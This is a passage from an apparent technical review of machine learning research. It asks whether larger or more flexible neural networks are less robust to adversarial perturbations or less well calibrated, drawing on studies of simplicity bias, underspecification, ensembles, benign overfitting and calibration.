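Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the preference for simple functions in a task small enough to analyse. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and a function labels each string 0 or 1. The network learns from the labels of 64 strings and predicts the other 64. Exactly 2^64 functions fit the training labels, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing.

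To find out which functions a network tends to compute before training, Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well its list of 128 labels compresses. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K). Since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, the two effects cancel, and the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. If the probability fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about 500 times as likely as those of complexity 10.

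Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by starting networks with larger random weights. These networks predicted much worse than those with smaller starting weights when the true function was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

They also tested capacity control by discarding every function above a complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the true function made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the network with the strong preference. This is the most direct evidence for the view, although it comes from a toy task. Larger starting weights also led to worse predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those tasks are too big for the full analysis.

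The training procedure may do little of the selecting. Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew random weights until a setting fit the sample. These networks predicted new cases about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Wilson's explanation is that simple functions that fit the sample occupy far more of the possible weight settings than complex ones do, and that adding parameters increases the simple functions' share. If so, the designer influences the selection mostly through the architecture and the starting weights.

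### Many functions that fit equally well

A preference for simplicity does not help to choose between equally simple functions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the number of infectious days. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with four infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.25, and so does a rate of 0.35 with ten days. But the model predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and 36% with the second.

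D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions that do equally well on ordinary test data. To see how much such functions can differ, they trained 50 image networks of the same design on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, including one on heavily pixelated copies of the test images.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
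|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones, and a network's accuracy on unaltered images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pre-training on 300 million images reduced the variation on pixelated images to 0.8 points, but on low-contrast images the pre-trained networks varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the others.

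Confidence can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random start of the last training stage. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type.

These results partly support the view. All 50 image networks came from the same class and the same sample, so neither can explain why some held up better than others. But the results also show that the built-in preference doesn't fully determine which solution training selects, because the outcome still depended on the random seed. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further, arguing that designers should distrust simple solutions to hard problems because they probably rely on superficial features that stop working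 outside the training conditions.

### Averaging over the functions that fit

If the sample doesn't determine which function is right, a designer can use several of them and average their probabilities. A group of networks trained from different random seeds is called a deep ensemble. Suppose five networks all give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95 in a clear image, so the average is also 0.95. In fog, three of them still give 0.95 but two give 0.05, and the average drops to 0.59. Any one of these networks alone would have reported high confidence in the fog, either for or against a pedestrian.

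Bayesian methods average the predictions of all the functions in the class, weighting each function by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training labels. If the true function were a random draw from the prior, and the calculation were exact, the averaged predictions would be perfectly calibrated. Neither condition holds for large networks, so practical methods average over a few approximate samples.

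Recent work on language models reduces the computation this requires by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the average has to cover only the added weights. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) reduced expected calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switched off parts of the added weights and reported good calibration with no loss of accuracy. They describe this as both averaging and control of surplus capacity, so the two approaches are not mutually exclusive.

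A broader comparison, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to these methods. It tested several of them against temperature scaling, which corrects a finished model's confidence with a single number fitted on held-out data. On test data like those used in training, temperature scaling was often competitive, though it needs much less computation. On one reasoning task, the differences between all the methods shrank as the training set grew, as one would expect if more data leave fewer functions to average over.

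Averaging can also make confidence too low. The averaged prediction's highest probability can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and averaging often raises accuracy. Both effects help if the members are over-confident, but if the members are already calibrated, the same effects make the ensemble under-confident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found this in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, and corrected it with temperature scaling.

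Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question whether disagreement between ensemble members measures uncertainty. They studied random-features models that interpolate, and proved that an infinite ensemble of them makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The spread among the members shows how much a prediction would change if the model were larger, which need not match how uncertain the data leave the prediction. The theorem covers numerical predictions, so it does not directly settle how averaging affects a classifier's probabilities, but it suggests that ensembles are little more robust than a single larger model. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles of graph neural networks typically raised the likelihood of the test data by only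 about 5%, compared with about 20% on an image-based reference task. The gains were no larger when the test data differed from the training data.

### What the guarantees cover under attack

The main objection to this view is that its guarantees cover ordinary error but not error on perturbed inputs. In the linear model with 10,000 weak features, the weights on those features are tiny, but together they form a vector of length 5. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by about 0.002, a fifth of its size, can change the prediction by about 1, enough to turn +1 into 0. A model that had not fitted the noise would ignore the weak features. The overfitting is benign for new inputs but not for attacked ones, and theorists have proved that this can happen in other settings.

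D'Amour and colleagues found a similar weakness in random-features models that use the minimum-norm solution. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one model, tripled its error. The same shift barely affected another model that was just as accurate but had different random features.

Defenders can answer that the bound based on weights, as Wilson states it, holds for any loss with a fixed range. An example can therefore count as an error whenever some allowed perturbation makes the function wrong. For a fixed function, these errors are still independent across examples, so the same derivation applies. If a 100-bit function is correct under every allowed perturbation on 90% of 50,000 training images, then with 95% confidence it is so on at least 87% of new ones. This bound does not depend on the adversarial VC dimension of the class. The same reasoning applies to confidence if the loss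 is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. In both cases, new inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample, so the guarantee would not cover the fifth type of camera.

This answer works only if training finds a simple function with a low robust error on the training set. A preference for simplicity does not ensure this, since the ordinarily trained network of Carmon and colleagues had 0% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training lowers robust error on the training set by changing which function is selected, without changing the class, which is good evidence that selection matters. But the CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues cite was 49 percentage points less accurate under attack on its test images than on its training images. With 50,000 training images, the bound allows a gap that wide only if the function takes at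 least about 35,000 bits to describe. Training had therefore found a function that resisted attacks on the training images but was not simple, as expected on the view that robust models need more capacity.

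## Does a more flexible class make models more brittle?

Larger networks tend to be slightly more robust after ordinary training. They also gain more from adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs, if there are enough new images to train them on. Letting a network fit wrong labels, which is easy to confuse with enlarging it, does the clearest harm.

### Larger networks with ordinary training

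Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how much of their accuracy image classifiers keep under attack. They used families of networks that come in several sizes, such as ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, and attacks that change each pixel by 1 to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Within a family, larger networks tended to keep more of their accuracy, though the difference was sometimes marginal and some families did not show it. Across families, size was a poor predictor of how much accuracy a network kept. Larger networks also did better in the width experiments of von Berg and colleagues, and in a comparison of 36 vision models by Zimmerli and colleagues. In that comparison, however, larger models tended to have larger training sets (a correlation of 0.59), and the attacks made visible changes to the images.

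Published results for language models are weaker still. Khachaturov and Mullins cite Howe and colleagues (2024) as finding little or no correlation between model size and robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues cite scaling results in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, although they gained more from efforts to defend them. For a model of fixed size, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders.

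Since parameter count is a poor measure of capacity, Khachaturov and Mullins also computed each network's effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine. The calculation starts from the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each of k independent directions. If these curvatures are λ₁, …, λₖ and z is a fixed positive constant, then

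effective dimensionality = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

A direction counts as nearly one parameter if its curvature is much larger than z, and as nearly zero if its curvature is much smaller. With z = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count as about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 parameters, for a total of 1.5.

In most families, larger networks had lower effective dimensionality, and networks with lower effective dimensionality kept more of their accuracy under attack. Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. Across networks of the same architecture trained in different ways, a drop of 10 in effective dimensionality went with a gain of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of accuracy kept. The straight-line fit explained at least 73% of the variation after Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers.

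This correlation is not evidence that small hypothesis classes make models less brittle. Effective dimensionality describes one trained network, and the same architecture can have a high or low value depending on its training. The result fits better with the view that training matters more than the size of the class. Khachaturov and Mullins also say they have not established cause and effect, and adversarial training could well change robustness and effective dimensionality separately.

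None of this makes ordinary training a defence, as the complete failure of Carmon and colleagues' ordinarily trained network under attack showed.

### Rare errors close to typical inputs

A network can be brittle even if its error rate on ordinary inputs is almost zero. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

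Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along the inner sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. On average, the nearest error they found was 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

The errors are furthest from the other points on the sphere if they all lie in one cap, a region cut off by a plane. In 500 dimensions, a random point's position along the cap's axis has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap containing 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at 0.104. Most points lie close to zero on this axis, so the cap is only about 0.10 from a typical point. To double that distance, the model would have to reduce its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

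This limit on the distance applies to models of any capacity, and capacity can affect it only by changing the error rate. But the theorem is specific to spheres, and photographs do not spread evenly over a sphere, so the figures don't apply to image classifiers.

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly if each of 500 coefficients, one per axis of the ellipsoid, lies between 0.59 and 1. When every training step used new points, all the coefficients ended up in this range. When the training set had a million points, more than 300 coefficients fell outside it, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the worst axes.

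The ellipsoids are a good example of a class that is too flexible for its sample. The correct label depends only on an input's length. Rules that compare the length with a threshold have a VC dimension of 1, and two examples, one from each sphere, are enough to choose a threshold that makes no errors. The ellipsoids can vary in hundreds of ways that the task doesn't need, and a million examples were not enough to determine all of them.

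But the size of the class was not the only cause. Gilmer and colleagues also started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution and continued training, and within 1,000 steps it made errors again. Training lowers the average loss, and it can do so by making the network more confident in most answers while making a few rare ones wrong.

### Fitting wrong labels

Suppose a training set contains a picture of a cat labelled "dog", and the model fits that label. It then predicts "dog" for that picture and often in a small region around it. Few new pictures fall inside the region, so the test error hardly changes. But many pictures of cats may be close enough for an attacker to move them into the region by altering them slightly.

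Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally likely balls of radius ρ, all inputs in a ball have the same true label, and annotators get 1% of labels wrong at random. A sample of 76,000 examples then contains about 760 wrong labels, or 7.6 per ball on average. The chance that a given ball has none is about e^(−7.6), or 0.0005, so with 95% probability every ball has at least one. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can move any input onto a mislabelled training example. A model that interpolates will be wrong there, so its robust error is 100%.

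The theorem covers every interpolating model, whatever class it comes from. One such model gives the true label everywhere except at the 760 mislabelled points. Its ordinary error is zero if the inputs vary continuously, but its robust error is still 100%. A smaller class therefore helps only if it cannot fit the wrong labels.

The theorem requires many training examples within reach of each test input. This is unrealistic for photographs, because a change of 8 brightness levels per pixel rarely turns one photograph into another. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more brittle than fitted noise alone would make them, and that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust. But they found that networks trained to convergence on noisy labels were more vulnerable. They also found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks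 did not fit some of them.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, with or without an attack, provided the perturbations are moderate. The two theorems are compatible, though they look like opposites, because training examples in a high-dimensional cluster can be so far apart that hardly any test input has a mislabelled one within reach of a perturbation.

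**Large weights.** Fitted noise can also do harm far from the mislabelled examples, by making a model's weights large. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied minimum-norm linear regression on inputs with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, the conditions under which overfitting is benign. They proved that the squared length of the weight vector is at least of order

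nσ² / T

where n is the number of examples, σ² the variance of the noise, and T the total variance of the weak directions. An attacker who can move an input by a distance α adds at least α² times the squared length to the average squared error. If σ² is much larger than T/n, the ordinary error approaches its minimum as the sample grows, while the error under attack grows without limit.

The linear model with 10,000 weak features had 100 examples, a noise variance of 0.25 and a total weak variance of 1, so the formula gives its weights a squared length of 25 and a length of 5. With 10,000 examples and 100 million weak features, each ±0.0001, the total weak variance is still 1. The fitted noise then adds an error of only about 0.005 to a typical prediction, down from 0.05. But the weights now have a length of 50, so moving the input by 0.1 can change the prediction by 5, up from 0.5.

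Hao and Zhang say their theorem disproves a conjecture suggested by the law of robustness, that overparameterisation helps when the true function is robust. The law does not imply that conjecture, and it already gives a similar answer for this example. A linear model has one parameter per feature, so p equals d, and √(nd/p) is √n however many features there are. If the model fully fits the noise, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 0.5 × √100 = 5, ignoring constants. Extra parameters can allow a smooth fit only if they make the model more flexible on the same inputs, but here each new parameter comes with a new feature for the attacker to change.

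A ridge penalty, the linear-regression form of weight decay, shortens the weight vector. Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang proved that no strength of penalty can both keep the error under attack bounded and let the ordinary error fall as fast as it does without a penalty. The ordinary error may still approach its minimum more slowly, which is a reasonable sacrifice for robustness. The designer can also avoid this conflict if the variances of the weak directions, or their true weights, fall off quickly, because dropping those directions then adds little error.

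**Very wide networks.** Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied networks so wide that the neural tangent kernel describes their training. The inputs are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube without large gaps or extreme concentrations, and the outputs are noisy values of a function with smoothness s. An attacker can move an input by up to r. Hou and colleagues proved that the lowest average squared error any method can guarantee under attack is of order

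r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term is the error the attack causes even when the true function is known, and the second is the usual error from learning the function from n examples. If d = 1, s = 1, n = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the terms are 0.0025 and 0.01. A wide network reaches this rate if training stops at the right time and s is above d/2.

If training continues until the network interpolates, the error under attack is instead at least a constant times log(n r^d). Here n r^d is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The network reproduces the noise at each of them, and the attacker can choose the worst. In the example above, there are about a hundred, and among a hundred Gaussian errors at least one is almost always larger than two standard deviations. More data gives the attacker more examples to choose from, so it makes an interpolating network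 worse under attack. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for interpolating methods more generally.

This result is strong in one or two dimensions but weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With r = 0.1 and ten dimensions, n r^d reaches 1 only at ten billion examples. In experiments, Hou and colleagues saw the error under attack fall and then rise during training on data with one, five and ten features, but with more features the error levelled off instead of growing sharply.

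### Interpolation without noise

Even when every label is correct, a model that doesn't fit them all exactly can be more robust than one that does. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear regression with standard Gaussian inputs, where the attacker can change an input only in ways that leave the true answer the same.

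Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, and the true weight vector has length 1. The examples give information about only half of the directions. The minimum-norm solution recovers the true vector at half its length and adds spurious weights of length 0.5 at right angles to it. An attacker can exploit only the spurious weights. A ridge penalty shrinks them faster than the correct part, so it is worth using if the attack is strong enough.

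Donhauser and colleagues' formula gives the interpolating model an average squared error of 0.50 without an attack and 0.77 when the attacker can move inputs by 0.4. The best penalty for that attack lowers the error under attack only slightly, to 0.75, and raises the error without an attack to 0.52. With eight times as many features as examples, the interpolating model's error under attack is 1.09, which is worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero.

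Hao and Zhang remark that an interpolating model is always robust when there is no noise, which seems to contradict this. They mean that its error under attack is bounded, because its weight vector is never longer than the true one. Donhauser and colleagues instead ask whether a penalised model would do better. Both statements are true, and together they suggest that noise causes the severe failures while lack of data causes milder ones.

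After removing doubtful images from the data, Donhauser and colleagues also found that stopping training early made neural networks more robust when telling handwritten 1s from 3s.

### Larger networks with adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a common CIFAR-10 recipe to find the worst version of each image during adversarial training. The recipe first changes each pixel at random by no more than 8 brightness levels, then makes ten rounds of adjustments. Each round calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss and moves the pixel 2 levels in that direction. Any pixel that ends up more than 8 levels from its original value is moved back to the limit. After the ten rounds, the network adjusts its weights using the altered image. Each training step takes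 about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

In a linear model, adversarial training works much like weight decay. An attacker who can move the input by α can change a linear prediction by α times the length of the weight vector. If the weight vector has length 5 and α = 0.1, an attack can raise an error of 0.2 to 0.7, which raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.49. Training can reduce this extra error only by shortening the vector. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proved that when adversarial training of a linear model converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty is set by the training process. So enlarging a class while training adversarially is a different test from enlarging it with no capacity control.

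In the MNIST experiments of Madry and colleagues (2018), accuracy under attack jumped once networks trained on adversarial examples passed a certain size. The smallest networks were underfitting, so the result shows that a class can be too small for robustness, but not that larger is always better.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found a problem they called robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, a network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Stopping earlier gives a more robust network. Accuracy on unattacked test images often doesn't fall, so a designer who monitors only that may train for too long.

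Bartoldson and colleagues measured what happens when networks and training sets grow together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted the loss, which combines performance on attacked and unattacked images, with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. With good generated images, the best use of extra computing power was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

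| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best of this type | 267 million | 70.7% |
| Smaller network, same computing budget | 79 million | 71.6% |
| Largest network, bigger budget | over 316 million | 73.7% |

The smaller network beat the previous best because it trained on more images with the same amount of computation. The largest network trained on 500 million images. These results support larger networks only if the data grow too. They are also weak evidence about overfitting, because in the runs used to fit the formula the networks trained on almost every image just once, so they had little chance to memorise any. In robust overfitting, a network trains on the same images many times. The formula also has no term that would let it predict worse performance from a larger network.

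Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, in July 2026. The newest entries dated from 2024, and the best model on CIFAR-10 used a modified version of the architecture of the largest network in the table. That model had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary models reach 99.5%. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered images. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this loss of accuracy to unusual but correctly labelled images, which adversarial training fails to fit, as it does mislabelled ones.

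Scaling up further looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. They put human accuracy at only about 90% because some attacks change what the picture shows. Of the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, they judged that 727 no longer fit their original label. The estimate is rough because only three people, all members of the research team, and one AI model judged the images.

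### An experiment to separate the causes

One real conflict remains over whether more capacity makes neural networks less robust. Hao and Zhang cite four empirical studies from 2019 to 2021 as evidence that it does, while Bartoldson and colleagues and von Berg and colleagues found that larger networks did better. Part of the conflict may be a matter of interpretation, since one of the four studies is by Rice and colleagues, whose main finding is about training for too long. The theorems can't settle the rest because they apply only to linear models or to networks whose features stay fixed during training.

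An experiment could settle whether a more flexible class makes models more brittle by independently varying the size of the network, the share of wrong labels, the number of examples and the strength of regularisation. It would start with images whose labels had been carefully checked, then flip a known share of the labels. Six widths, four noise levels, four sample sizes and four strengths of weight decay, including none, make 384 combinations. Using both ordinary and adversarial training, with five random seeds for each, would mean training 3,840 networks. Since adversarial training takes nine times as much compute, the whole experiment would take about 19,200 times the compute of an average ordinary run.

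Researchers should train each network until its training error stops falling, saving copies along the way. They could then compare a small and a large network at the same training error, which would separate the effect of size from the effect of interpolation. They should also measure the capacity of each width by how well networks of that width can fit random labels, and estimate margins with the same attacks on correctly labelled test images.

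The four explanations make different predictions:

- If the class is too flexible for its sample, robust error should rise with width when there is no weight decay. The rise should shrink as the sample grows.
- If robust models need more capacity, robust error should fall with width, most of all among networks that have fitted wrong labels. The width at which it levels off should increase with the number of examples.
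- If the sample is at fault, the number and accuracy of the labels should matter far more than width or weight decay.
- If training matters most, networks of the same width and sample should differ widely according to the training method, the stopping time and the seed.

The networks trained without wrong labels would be the most informative. The law of robustness gives no bound for them, so if the wider ones were still more brittle, fitting noise could not be the reason.

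## Does a more flexible class make confidence less reliable?

The best-known evidence that a more flexible class makes confidence less reliable comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). They cite a 2005 finding by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. By 2017 this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network with a 1998 design was wrong on 44.9% of test images and had an expected calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer residual network (ResNet) was wrong on 27.8%, but its calibration error was 16.5%. A third network was right on 72% of the images, with an average confidence of 87%.

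Guo and colleagues then varied the size of ResNets on CIFAR-100, first adding layers and then widening each layer. Larger networks had lower test error but much higher calibration error. In the 110-layer network, increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

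Their explanation is that once a network gets almost every training image right, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. If nine in ten of its answers on new images are right, raising its confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 on every new image changes no answer but raises the average loss on those images from 0.33 to 0.47 (in the two-class case). Late in training, one network overfitted its probabilities in this way, so its test loss rose even though its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

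These experiments varied the network's size but not the number of examples, and Guo and colleagues said they could not claim cause and effect. Calibration error also depends on how hard the task is. An over-confident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 0.4%, but it misclassified only 2% of the images.

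### Newer image models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where each family is one design in several sizes. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The two best, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the layers that apply one small filter across a whole image.

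| Model on ImageNet | Test error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 152-layer ResNet (2017) | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 22.3% | 1.9% |
| Smaller Vision Transformer | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| Larger Vision Transformer | 11.8% | 1.7% |

The comparison between the two studies is rough, because Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and Minderer and colleagues used 100.

Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images. In a family of ResNets called BiT, the version with 25.5 million parameters had a calibration error of about 1.8% after temperature scaling, and the version with 388 million had between 2.4% and 3.1%. Training for longer, which doesn't change the hypothesis class, had a similar effect. It cut the larger network's test error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its calibration error from 1.9% to 2.8%. Varying the number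 of pre-training images from 1.3 million to 300 million made no consistent difference.

On images with added blur, pixelation or other damage, the effect of size reversed in most families. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the damage grew, but tended to worsen more slowly in larger models.

Larger models are therefore slightly less well calibrated, the same direction that Guo and colleagues reported, but only on images like those in training, and a model's design matters more than its size. The greater accuracy of larger models may also outweigh their poorer calibration. Minderer and colleagues considered a hospital that refers low-confidence cases to a doctor, and calculated the combined cost of referrals and mistakes. In nearly all practical cases, that cost was lower for the more accurate model in a family than for the better-calibrated one.

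Large networks can also be under-confident, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models often are. One known cause is label smoothing, in which the designer trains a network towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1. Minderer and colleagues found that this lowers confidence without making a network better calibrated overall. A network trained this way can look well calibrated on damaged images, where other networks are over-confident, but badly calibrated on clean ones.

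### Over-confidence with few parameters

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a small linear model is over-confident even when the examples far outnumber its parameters. Overparameterisation is therefore not the only cause of over-confidence, though it is easy to blame because a model's weights and confidence can grow without limit on separable data.

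Bai and colleagues studied inputs x whose d features are independent standard Gaussian variables. The label is "yes" with probability σ(w · x), where w is the true weight vector and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The learner fits a weight vector ŵ by logistic regression with no penalty on the weights, so the class contains the true model, and the logistic loss is the right one for these labels. Bai and colleagues let d and the number of examples n grow together in a fixed ratio. They proved that if d/n is small, then for every p above one half, the inputs to which the model assigns probability p of "yes" are labelled "yes" less often than p, by roughly C × d/n, where C depends on p and on the length of w.

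The proof rests on a formula for the true frequency of "yes" among the inputs for which the model reports p. If θ is the angle between w and ŵ, and Z is a standard Gaussian variable, that frequency is the average over Z of

σ( (‖w‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w‖ × sin θ × Z )

Here σ⁻¹(p) is the score at which the model outputs probability p. This score determines the input's position along ŵ but does not determine its position perpendicular to ŵ. The first term is the part of the true score that follows from the position along ŵ. The second is the part that varies between inputs with the same output probability.

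Suppose the true weight vector has length 2, the fitted one is 30% longer, at 2.6, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. A reported probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of 2.20. The multiplier in the first term is (2 / 2.6) × 0.9 = 0.69, so the true scores of these inputs average 1.52. Since sin θ is 0.44, they vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.87. If every true score were exactly 1.52, "yes" would be right 82% of the time. The variation lowers this to about 79%, because σ flattens at high scores, so a true score above the average raises the probability less than one equally far below lowers it. At a reported 0.99, the model is wrong about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

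The fitted vector is too long and points in a slightly wrong direction, and either fault alone causes over-confidence. If its length were correct, at 2, but the angle stayed the same, predictions reported at 0.90 confidence would still be correct only 85% of the time. The vector would have to be about 1.6 long, shorter than the true one, for them to be correct 90% of the time. A penalty on large weights can therefore improve calibration even though the true weights are large. Bai and colleagues agree that such a penalty generally helps, as long as it doesn't turn the vector too far from the true direction, but they add that the best strength for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

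Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was over-confident at every sample size, and most over-confident at the smallest. It was also over-confident on 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions. But over-confidence partly depends on the shape of σ. When they replaced σ with a specially designed curve, they found slight under-confidence at reported probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

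The theorem shows that a model can be over-confident without being overparameterised, but it supports the broader view that over-confidence comes from a class too flexible for its sample. The gap is proportional to d/n, where d is both the number of parameters and the VC dimension of these linear rules (which have no constant term). With 100 features, increasing the sample from 1,000 examples to 10,000 would cut the gap roughly tenfold, and so would dropping 90 irrelevant features with the original 1,000 examples.

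### More parameters at a fixed sample size

In logistic regression, each new parameter comes with a new input feature, so Bai and colleagues' result can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of a harder problem. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two with a random-features model, whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They fixed the numbers of input features and examples, with two examples per input feature, and varied only the number of random features. The labels were so noisy that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on about 33% of inputs. For each model, they calculated how often "yes" was right when the model gave it a probability of 0.75.

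With almost no penalty on the weights, over-confidence was worst at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label. There, predictions made with 0.75 confidence were right only half the time. Adding parameters beyond the threshold improved calibration, although the model remained over-confident. A larger class can therefore be better calibrated than a smaller one on the same sample. Test error follows a similar pattern, known as double descent.

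The effect of a penalty depended on how Clarté and colleagues chose its strength. The strength that minimised test error removed the peak in test error but not the peak in over-confidence, and the model was over-confident at every size, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal. The strength that minimised test loss gave better calibration, and the model went from over-confident to slightly under-confident as the number of parameters grew.

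An empirical Bayes classifier was the best calibrated of the practical methods, staying close to perfect calibration at every size. Like other Bayesian methods, it averages the predictions of many weight settings. It also uses the training data to set the width of the prior, choosing the width that maximises the evidence, which is the average probability that settings drawn from the prior assign to the training labels. If the prior is very wide, most of the weights are large, and their confident predictions give almost no probability to labels that noise has flipped. The evidence is also low for a very narrow prior, because every label gets a probability near one half. It is highest at a width that matches how predictable the labels are.

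This method corrects both faults in the formula of Bai and colleagues. The choice of prior keeps the weight vector from becoming too long. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about its direction, because weight vectors that point in different directions disagree about many inputs, which moves the average prediction towards one half. Averaging alone was not enough, because the same classifier was also over-confident when Clarté and colleagues gave it the penalty that minimised test error. Their calculations assume Gaussian inputs and a fixed first layer, so the results may not apply to ordinary networks.

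### Confidence during training

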